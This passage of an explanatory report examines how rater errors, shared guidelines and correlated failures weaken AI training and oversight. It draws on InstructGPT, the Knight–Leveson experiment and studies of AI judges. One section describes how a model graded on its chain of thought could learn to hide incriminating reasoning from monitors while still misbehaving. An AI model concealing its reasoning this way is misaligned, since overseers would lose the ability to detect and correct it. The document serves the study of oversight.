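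The researchers worried that translators in the second round would trust the existing marks too much. They took one document for each of two language pairs and falsely marked as major errors short phrases in which none of three earlier translators had found anything wrong. They expected the second-round translators to leave almost none of these marks in place, but 12.8% were left unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German.

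The averages hide large differences between translators. The median translator left 8.8% of the false marks in place for one language pair and 13.5% for the other, while one English–German translator left 78.8%. Planted errors are useful for finding such a person, because a manager who looked only at the finished work would see someone who agreed with colleagues most of the time. The individual figures are rough, however, because there was only one document per language pair.

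False marks test whether people reject bad criticism, but not whether they notice real errors. When translators rechecked their own work, they marked 30% more errors for Chinese to English and 41% more for English to German, so even professionals miss many errors on a first reading. Second readings also brought separate groups of translators into closer agreement about where the errors were. Riley and colleagues take this as a sign of better quality, which is reasonable because the groups had not seen each other's marks, though they could still have missed the same errors.

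For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had found it in review. OpenAI used these examples to train CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of code. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than people paid to review the code did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real ones.

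A planted bug is useful because the person who planted it knows it is there, even if the program has other, unknown bugs. But people plant the kinds of mistake they can think of, so the researchers also tested CriticGPT on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. On those, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those written by people 63% of the time.

### What rating teams report doing

For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed ten people in late 2025 about how they check labels. Eight looked through a sample to see whether the labels seemed right, seven calculated agreement between raters, and only four compared labels with gold answers. The interviewees often put agreement first even when they doubted it was the best measure, because reviewers of their papers expected it. Hardly anyone gave a rater the same item again later to see whether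 the answer changed, although this would catch careless raters without an answer key or a second person. All ten interviewees held research roles, so their answers are a weak guide to what commercial rating companies do.

Some interviewees also worried about online workers who secretly use AI to answer. This particularly threatens repeated labels, because three raters who paste an item into the same chatbot will probably agree, and the manager will have paid for three labels without getting three independent judgments.

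*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI evaluations collect three to five ratings per item. Many of the resulting datasets don't record which rater gave which label across items. Without rater identifiers, nobody can fit a Dawid–Skene model, spot a rater who accepts every false mark, or remove a dishonest rater's labels afterwards.

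Missing identifiers also make results look more certain than they are, because one harsh rater can affect many items. Pandita and colleagues simulated a comparison between a good model and a copy with 30% of its responses altered, using a dataset of online comments that the same raters had labelled in batches of twenty. Telling the two models apart on accuracy took 500 labels when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them.

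Harvey and colleagues distinguish three causes of poor ratings: raters who ignore the instructions, ambiguous instructions, and items that don't contain enough information for anyone to answer. They cite research in which managers blamed raters for all low agreement and refused to pay many of them. Replacing those raters would not have helped if the instructions were ambiguous. People also sometimes disagree because they hold different values, in which case it may be better to keep several labels than to force a single one.

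### When the answer key is wrong

In one of Snow and colleagues' tasks, workers decided whether "president" in each of 177 passages meant the head of a company, the head of a foreign country or the president of the United States. The majority's answer differed from the experts' only once, on a passage that began with the Egyptian president saying he would visit Libya. Nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed with the experts' answer, which was the head of a company.

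If this had been a gold item, the manager would have marked those nine workers down and rewarded the tenth. The mistake was easy to notice because so many people failed and it was obvious once someone looked. A manager should therefore recheck any gold item that good raters tend to get wrong. Rechecking these items won't catch mistakes that the raters share with the person who wrote the key. In the 2019 summarising experiment, a colleague writing gold answers from the same instructions would probably have approved of copied summaries, and the raters who liked them would have scored full marks. Two of Harvey's interviewees similarly said that gold labels will systematically miss problems if they don't represent the thing being measured.

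As with an audit, the best protection is to base the answer key on a standard other than the guidelines. Whoever writes the key could judge a summary by what readers need and check a factual answer against the original documents. If raters who follow the guidelines perfectly then fail many gold items, the guidelines are probably at fault.

Some outputs, such as a long proof or a plan for a laboratory experiment that no expert has tried, are too hard for anyone available to write a gold answer. Managers can still plant an error in one of these outputs, and they know for certain when a rater misses it. But raters who catch every planted error have shown only that they can find mistakes a person could invent. The model's own mistakes may be harder to see, and nobody can count how many of those the raters missed.

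## Who writes the rules, rates, trains and tests: the InstructGPT pipeline

Gold items can't expose a mistake in the guidelines if the person who wrote the guidelines also wrote the answer key. Businesses have long dealt with a similar problem by splitting the steps of a payment among different people. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this practice into rules for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*.

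Their example is a company buying goods. Someone must place the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. An employee who controls all four steps can order from a company that doesn't exist, record a delivery that never came and pay the invoice. The books will balance, and only a person who goes to the warehouse will notice anything wrong. If different people handle the steps, the employee needs an accomplice to commit this fraud.

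Clark and Wilson applied the same idea to software. In their model, employees can change important records only by running approved programs, and the person who certifies a program may not run it. So it takes at least two people to change what counts as a proper transaction and then exploit the change. Two people can still collude, so Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs a step, for much the same reason that a server should assign code reviewers at random.

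A small team may not have enough people to give each person only one job, but it can still apply the rule to each transaction. A clerk can prepare some payments and approve others, as long as they never approve a payment they prepared. Companies can also separate duties sensibly without meeting Clark and Wilson's exact rules. Nash and Poland described a widely used commercial product that did this.

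A team that trains an AI system can get good figures at every stage even if its guidelines are wrong. This can happen when the raters follow the guidelines, the reward model predicts their ratings, and the testers use the same guidelines.

### One preference, from instruction to model

OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is unusually well documented. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers trained GPT-3, a model that often just continued whatever text it received, to do what users asked. The paper also describes a fault in InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball, although the researchers thought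 the pumpkin would probably explode.

They suspected that this habit came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or willingness to admit uncertainty. If they were right, the preference reached the model like this:

1. The researchers wrote the instruction, along with the rest of the guidelines.
2. They chose the raters, about 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, looking for roughly 75% agreement. They also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive requests.
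3. A rater ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, putting a cautious answer above a blunt one. A ranking of nine answers without ties gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
4. The researchers trained the reward model to predict the winners.
5. They trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 requests and no further human labels. The model could therefore learn to be cautious on questions that no rater had seen.
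6. Contractors judged the finished model's answers.

In the fourth step, the reward model gives each answer a score, r. The training method assumes that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Nothing in this formula distinguishes an answer that is better from one that the raters were told to prefer.

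To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so nobody could outvote a careless rater. A second rater would have done little to reduce the hedging, because both would have read the same instruction. All 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but people can understand an instruction that is bad. The researchers noticed the hedging when they used the model themselves.

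### What the held-out raters could reveal

Ouyang and colleagues worried that the model might have learned the particular tastes of its 40 training raters. They hired a second, unscreened group of raters from the same vendors and never used this group's labels for training. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did.

The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices made by raters in the group left out. Both results are good evidence that the system had not merely memorised individual raters' quirks.

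Training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and held-out raters 77.3% of the time. The held-out raters were unscreened, so their higher agreement is a little surprising, though the two groups may not have rated equally difficult items. The earlier formula for inferring accuracy from agreement would put the raters' accuracy at about 84% and 87%, but it assumes that raters don't share mistakes. The held-out raters presumably had the same guidelines as the training raters, so a fault in the guidelines would have misled both groups and could even have raised their agreement.

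Screening can hide such a fault too. A candidate who keeps disagreeing with the researchers may be careless or may have noticed something they missed, and a test of agreement would reject the candidate in either case. The held-out group was not screened this way, but its members still judged the kinds of answers the researchers chose to show them, by criteria the researchers had written.

The researchers learned more from public tests, which they chose but other people had written. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. The public tests confirmed that it was more truthful, but two tests of social bias showed no improvement, and an early version did worse than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tasks. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the final stage of training.

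Ouyang and colleagues also used a different standard for their final evaluations. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. Changing the standard can expose faults that the training guidelines encouraged. The researchers acknowledged one such fault, that the model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. They had left the problem of when to refuse for later work.

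### What goes unseen when people hold two jobs

The researchers wrote InstructGPT's guidelines, trained its reward model and designed its tests. The contractors rated answers for training and scored most of the answers in the main tests. The table shows what can go wrong when the same people hold any two of these four jobs.

| Jobs held by the same people | Error that can go unseen | In InstructGPT |
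|---|---|---|
| Writing guidelines and rating | The authors fill gaps in the guidelines from memory and never discover that the text is incomplete | Mostly separate |
| Writing guidelines and training the reward model | They change the guidelines to make ratings easier to predict, and the ratings get further from what users need | Combined |
| Writing guidelines and testing | A mistaken rule sets both the target and the pass mark | Combined |
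| Rating and training the reward model | A rater who has planted bad labels can make sure that quality checks don't remove them | Separate |
| Rating and testing | Raters approve the habits that they taught the model | Combined |
| Training the reward model and testing | Trainers choose tests on which the model does well, or adjust it until it passes | Combined |

Having the same person write the guidelines and test the model is probably the most dangerous combination, because a single honest mistake can go unnoticed, leaving no disagreement for anyone to investigate. A different tester doesn't help much unless they also use a different standard.

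Clark and Wilson were mainly concerned with fraud, and separating duties also gives some protection against it in OpenAI's pipeline. A dishonest rater could not choose which labels to keep, and a researcher who wanted to plant labels would have needed a contractor's help or a way to alter the files. But the researchers could have slanted the guidelines and the tests on their own.

### How instructions and forms shape the answers

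Whoever designs a rating task has a lot of influence over the results, even if they label nothing. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for which paid workers had written questions to test language models. The instructions contained a few example questions, and on average 72.7% of these shared the same short pattern of words. The workers copied the pattern into 60.5% of the questions they wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, every example contained "how long", as did 87.6% of the workers' questions.

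When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the patterns became much less common. This suggests that workers didn't write "how long" simply because it is the natural way to ask about duration. Showing more examples didn't necessarily help. In five datasets, which had relatively many examples, the workers used the pattern even more often than the instructions did.

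The patterns were about as common in the test questions as in the training questions, so the tests made models look better than they were. Smaller models trained on the full datasets scored an average of 56.4 on test questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. For larger models, the gap was about one point. The gap could be much larger when the researchers trained a model only on questions with the pattern. On a dataset of worker-written numerical questions, many about American football, the model scored 75.7 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the others.

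These models are old, and the workers were writing questions rather than choosing between answers. The problem still applies to preference data, since a team that collects training and test ratings under the same instructions may be measuring how well the model learned those instructions. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample of examples, so no single pattern influences everyone.

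The form that raters fill in also affects their judgments. In Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, 33 students on a graduate computer science course judged pairs of AI answers from 720 conversations. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. Two people judged each pair.

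When Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out preferences from people's scores, two people agreed on 54% of pairs. When people chose directly, they agreed on 59%. Each person's direct choices matched the preferences worked out from their own scores only 60% of the time, so people were about as likely to disagree with themselves across the two methods as with someone else using the same method.

Most of the mismatches involved a tie on one form. People reversed their preference in only 12% of cases, and some of those reversals may just reflect people answering differently from day to day. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions vague, and detailed guidelines might have brought the results from the two forms closer together. Still, the two forms mostly led people to disagree about different pairs. A team that uses only one form could easily conclude that certain answers are hard to judge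 when the form is partly responsible.

Harvey and colleagues describe this as the difference between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability. To check validity, somebody has to ask whether the guidelines and the form measure the right thing, and their author may be badly placed to do so.

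### Who does these jobs now

AI companies have since written down more of the rules and handed more of the rating to machines. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Outsiders can criticise these documents and compare a model's behaviour with them. InstructGPT's users could do neither until the researchers published their paper. But raters usually need more detailed guidelines than these, and a mistake in unpublished guidelines is as hard for outsiders to find as it was in 2022.

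Companies still buy ratings from vendors, which recruit and pay the raters. Companies also use AI graders, language models that score an answer or a record of a task. A grader often works from a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. People may write the rubric but never see most of the answers graded with it.

OpenAI has also trained reasoning models to work through written safety specifications before they answer. Earlier models had to infer the rules from many labelled examples, so this method removes some of the errors that raters introduce. But it also makes the specification more important, because if the grader uses the same document as the model, it will give full marks to a model that has learned a mistake from it.

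Testing has become somewhat more separate from training. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, as OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* describes. The people testing each model had not trained it, and its developer had not designed the tests. But the models were already public, so the exercise could not have stopped the release of an unsafe one.

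### Keeping the chain of thought from the graders

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Overseers can read this text, or have another model read it, for signs that the model is cheating or planning to mislead someone. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

OpenAI therefore has a policy of not letting graders score the chain of thought (CoT) during training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (reinforcement learning) gives the company's reasons. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks well behaved, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while misbehaving as before. The policy applies separation of duties to information. The grader determines what the model learns and the monitor checks the result, so the grader is not given the chain of thought that the monitor relies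 on.

OpenAI has come to rely on this evidence more. In September 2026 it said that it monitored everything its Astra model did, including the model's chains of thought, and that the model had to go through an alignment evaluation before employees could use it more widely.

The policy has not always worked. A new automated system found that graders had accidentally scored chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. OpenAI found no clear loss in monitors' ability to read the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with it.

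So the harm was probably small, but the separation depended on engineers configuring each run correctly. Clark and Wilson wanted computer systems to enforce such rules. Software could remove the chain of thought from every record before a grader receives it, and refuse to start a training run where this isn't possible. Even that would not isolate the chain of thought completely, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and rewarding certain answers can also change how it reasons.

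### The costs of separate jobs

A rater who finds a flaw in the guidelines may have no way to tell the people who wrote them. InstructGPT's researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, and they kept the contractor team small partly to make communication easier. When a vendor supplies hundreds of raters, they may have to go through the vendor's managers to reach the guideline writers. A rater who ignores a bad rule may also fail gold items based on that rule, and would then quickly learn to follow it.

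One of the main advantages of having many raters is that someone is likely to notice a flaw in the guidelines, but this helps only if the report reaches someone who can change them. If each of 500 raters independently has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will. A company could let raters mark any item for which the guidelines seem to require the wrong answer, leave those items out of the raters' accuracy scores, and have someone other than the guidelines' author read the complaints.

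Open communication also carries a risk, because every rater who reads a researcher's reply about a difficult case may adopt the researcher's opinion. Collecting independent ratings before the researcher replies is safer.

Separation can also make faults harder to explain. The InstructGPT researchers could connect the hedging with the instruction about humility because they had written the instruction and used the model. A tester who had never seen the guidelines might have noticed the same fault without guessing its cause. Testers should therefore be able to read the guidelines, preferably after recording their own judgement of the model.

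Finally, two teams may be separate only on paper. If one manager sets the deadlines and bonuses of both the trainers and the testers, that manager can pressure the testers to pass a model and needs no accomplice to do it. The testers may also pass the model without being asked, because they know when the manager wants to release it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and another before its public release. It says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A board committee is less tied to the release schedule than a team of testers, but "may" leaves open which decisions it will see, and it will usually depend on employees for the evidence. The committee's independence is most useful if it can order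 its own tests and stop a release without the agreement of the executives who want it.

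## Programs written separately that failed together: the Knight–Leveson experiment

Two teams can work for different managers, never speak to each other and still make the same mistake. In the 1980s, software engineers measured how often this happens to programmers. They could measure it far more precisely than anyone can for human overseers, because a computer can run a program a million times and record every failure.

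Knight and Leveson tested a method called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all N versions at once and compares their outputs. If one version has a fault, the others outvote it. If versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 fail independently, any two of them fail together on only one input in a million.

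By then, some systems already used separately written programs. Two such programs controlled the Airbus A310's wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways used a pair for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the two disagreed. Some engineers hoped that voting would let them use less reliable programs, and one proposal was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists. Others wanted to simplify testing by treating an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed, much as some teams treat agreement between raters as accuracy.

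### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads radar reflections, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and determines whether to launch an interceptor.

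The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email, so that nobody gave away hints in conversation. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared.

Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs, which they estimated equaled about twenty years of use. They compared the outputs with those of a "gold" program that had already undergone several million tests. A version failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's. This comparison would have missed a fault shared by the gold program and all 27 versions, but finding one would only have strengthened the case against independence.

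Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst was right on 99%. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Given the 27 failure counts, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 127 inputs if their failures were independent, but they did so on 1,255.

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
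|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting would have helped, but far less than the theory of independent failures predicted. In the same counts, averaged over every possible panel of three versions, at least two of the three failed on about 37 inputs per million. This is 19 times better than a single version, but the theory predicted about one per million. No more than eight versions ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time, but hardly any project could afford to write 27 versions.

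### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. The faults found in only one version were often slips. In one program, for example, the programmer had typed y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures.

The shared faults tended to be misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in pure mathematics, but the cosine barely changes near zero degrees (the cosine of one degree is 0.99985), so a computer with limited precision can treat two different angles as equal. Other programmers, testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked whether the angle at one point was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed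 every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, and the researchers suggested that some parts may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests may remove random slips more easily than misconceptions, which would leave shared faults as a larger proportion of those that remain.

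Using programmers from different universities and with different levels of experience did little to prevent shared failures. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected versions from both universities. A California participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program with faults that caused failures on the same inputs as faults in the program of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

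### The dispute with the method's defenders

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the student programmers had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the program was too small. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six versions, where testers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair.

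Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The later UCLA experiment used a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

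The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's position is a replication by a group that included John Kelly, one of their critics. It used 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Better development methods might still have reduced joint failures, but Knight and Leveson said no experiment had shown this.

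Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a panel as having failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Such a disagreement at least shows that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that the purpose of voting is to keep a system working. That is a good answer for an aircraft in flight, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model can stop and investigate, so reviewers who are wrong in different ways do less harm. But if reviewers are only asked whether an output is safe, all those who are wrong give the same answer.

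Testing may not remove shared faults either. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson later studied eight versions of a program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused joint failures. Knight and Leveson suggested that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. For example, someone who forgets that the angle could be 180 degrees is unlikely to write a test for it.

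Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for one program, and they did not claim that N-version programming should never be used. They advised against relying on it where lives depended on extreme reliability calculated by assuming independence.

### Why working separately is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even if their programmers share nothing but the task. They consider two programs picked at random from all those that different programmers might have written for the task. For each input x, θ(x) (theta) is the share of all these possible programs that fail on it, so a hard input has a high θ.

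1. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). Since we picked them separately, both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Averaged over all the inputs the programs will meet, one program fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²], where E means the average.
3. If failures were independent, both would fail with probability (E[θ])². The difference, E[θ²] − (E[θ])², is the variance of θ. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard.

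The same reasoning applies to people who review AI outputs. Suppose that 90% of items are easy, and a random reviewer gets them wrong 2% of the time, while the other 10% are hard, and a reviewer gets them wrong 60% of the time. One reviewer is wrong on 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 7.8% of items. If their errors were independent, two reviewers would both be wrong on 0.078² = 0.6% of items. But because the same items are hard for both, they are both wrong on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6%, six times as many.

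If the first reviewer makes a mistake, there is a 77% chance that the item is hard, so the second reviewer's chance of making the same mistake rises from 7.8% to 47%.

Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote doesn't help much in this example.

| Reviewers | Majority wrong | Majority wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 7.9% | Less than 0.001% |
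| Very many | 10% | Almost 0% |

Three reviewers do best, and fifteen do slightly worse than one. Most reviewers are wrong on the hard items, so a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer on those items. Eckhardt and Lee had raised the possibility of an optimal number of program versions.

### Making the versions different on purpose

In this model, all the programmers come from the same pool. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the model describes teams that are free to work as they like, whereas a later generalisation covers teams whose managers require them to work differently from one another. Littlewood and Miller (1989) presented that generalisation in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*.

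Suppose one team uses method A and the other uses method B, and call the difficulty of an input under each method θ_A and θ_B. The probability that both programs fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and then the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood reached the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* by generalising a model of hardware failures.

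In the example above, suppose a second group of reviewers uses another method and finds a different 10% of items hard. Reviewers in each group are still wrong on 7.8% of items, but two reviewers, one from each group, are both wrong on only 0.27%. This is less than half the rate for two reviewers whose errors are independent, and a thirteenth of the rate for two who use the same method.

Managers can sometimes choose methods that rule out a known shared mistake. To test whether three points lie on a line, one team could measure an angle while another calculates the area of the triangle. The area is zero whether the angle is zero or 180 degrees, so the second team can't make the mistake of checking for only one of those angles. Mistakes that nobody has thought of are harder to plan for, and two methods that look different may also prove hard to get right on the same inputs.

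If failures are very rare, testing can't establish whether separately written programs fail independently. For some aircraft systems, engineers interpret the US aviation regulator's requirement as at most one critical failure in a billion hours. Running a single system for that long would take about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such levels of reliability. A company would have the same problem showing that two reviewers almost never miss the same catastrophic flaw.

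### AI judges make many of the same mistakes

Interest in N-version programming largely faded because writing several versions of a program was expensive. Language models have made code cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many programs written to the same specification. A panel of AI judges is just as easy to assemble, but the judges may have been trained on much of the same text.

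Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed, so buying AI judges from several companies is not enough to make them independent.

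*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap after allowing for chance. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The overlap also tended to grow as models became more capable. This is worrying for a company that plans to rely more on AI judges as its models improve, because the remaining mistakes may be the ones the judges share.

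### Four models and 136 people look for fake photographs

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, compared how AI models and people judge the kind of image evidence that turns up in small legal disputes. They collected 200 real photographs of subjects such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators each make a fake counterpart of every photograph. Four AI models from three companies judged all 1,400 images, and 136 people without forensic training judged twenty each.

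The models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 9.9% expected if their errors had been independent. Across images, the correlation between any two models' correctness was between 0.66 and 0.84, compared with only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model.

Much of the overlap comes from differences in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. On average, the models caught 98% of the images from the easiest generator and 6% of those from the hardest. If the models erred independently on each generator's images, at the error rates Tan and colleagues report for each model, about 29% of the fakes would get past all four. Differences between generators therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the gap between 9.9% and 38.8%. The rest presumably comes from other features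 that made particular images hard for all four models.

People sometimes noticed things that the models missed. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models, which had checked for flaws in the lighting and textures, classified it as real with high confidence, but a participant objected that nobody would serve burnt food that way.

The low correlation with people should be read cautiously, because the analysis had only two or three human judgments per image. Random mistakes by individuals would lower the correlation even if people and models found the same images hard. People were also more suspicious in general. They caught 49% of the fakes from the hardest generator, but they called 36% of the real photographs fake. A court that rejected every image that a person or a model doubted would catch more fakes but also throw out much genuine evidence.

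Even so, people and models corrected some of each other's errors. On 18.8% of images, most people were right and most models were wrong. On 10.4%, the reverse was true. On another 15.2%, both majorities were wrong, so combining their votes could not have helped. These figures will change as models and generators improve, but they support the case for pairing an AI judge with a person instead of another AI judge.

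### How shared bias produces certainty

Suppose a rater has preferred the longer of two AI answers, and a manager wants to check this label. The manager can ask each of a series of AI judges whether the label is right, without showing any judge the others' verdicts. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that if the judges share a strong enough bias towards longer answers, a manager who treats their verdicts as independent will become almost certain that a wrong label is right.

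In their model, the probability that a judge supports the label is

1 / (1 + e^−(s + b))

Here s is the judge's ability to tell right from wrong, which equals +w if the label is right and −w if it is wrong, so a larger w means a better judge. The bias b makes judges more likely to support the label, and is zero if they are unbiased. With w = 1, unbiased judges support a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. But if b = 2, they support a wrong label 73% of the time, as often as unbiased judges support a right one.

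A manager who knows w but ignores the bias will update by Bayes' rule. Each supporting verdict multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each opposing verdict divides them by the same number. Suppose the label is wrong, the judges are biased and the manager starts with even odds. On average, about 14.6 of twenty judges will support the label and 5.4 will oppose it, which moves the manager's odds to about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong label.

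The same thing happens whenever b is greater than w. Each judge is then more likely than not to support the wrong label, so in the long run supporting verdicts outnumber opposing ones and the odds grow without limit. The Dawid–Skene model can go wrong in the same way.

Modelling the bias prevents this false certainty, but the manager still can't learn which label is right. When b = 2w, a wrong label with biased judges produces the same pattern of verdicts as a right label with unbiased judges. Suppose that before any inspections the manager thinks the label is 50% likely to be right and, separately, that the judges are 25% likely to be biased. As the manager asks more judges, the probability that the label is right settles at 75%. If b is close but not equal to 2w, each inspection provides very little information, and halving the gap between b and 2w cuts that information to about a quarter.

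Yang and colleagues found a very similar result in real data. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, later AI judgments supported the first judge's choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. A manager who paid for more of those judgments would have learned almost nothing about whether the first judge was right.

### What kind of evidence breaks the tie

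The manager needs a source whose bias, relative to its ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, is weaker or stronger than the current judges'. One option is to ask someone to label the item from scratch instead of asking whether the existing label is right. More verdicts from the same judges won't help, nor will verdicts from new judges with the same bias and ability.

Suppose the people who label from scratch are slightly better judges, with w = 1.2, and the bias affects them less, with b = 0.8. If the original label is right and there is no bias, the new label will differ from it 23% of the time. If the original is wrong and the bias is present, the two will differ 60% of the time. One disagreement would lower the manager's confidence in the original label from 75% to 54%, and a second would lower it to 31%.

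Relabelling doesn't help if the bias affects new labels just as strongly relative to their reliability. Yang and colleagues give an example involving the publication date of *The Hobbit*. The original label was correct, but the researchers had given two AI judges a background note with the wrong date. One judge inspected the label and rejected it, and the other replaced it with an incorrect one. A third model, which looked up the evidence itself and wasn't given the note, restored the correct label.

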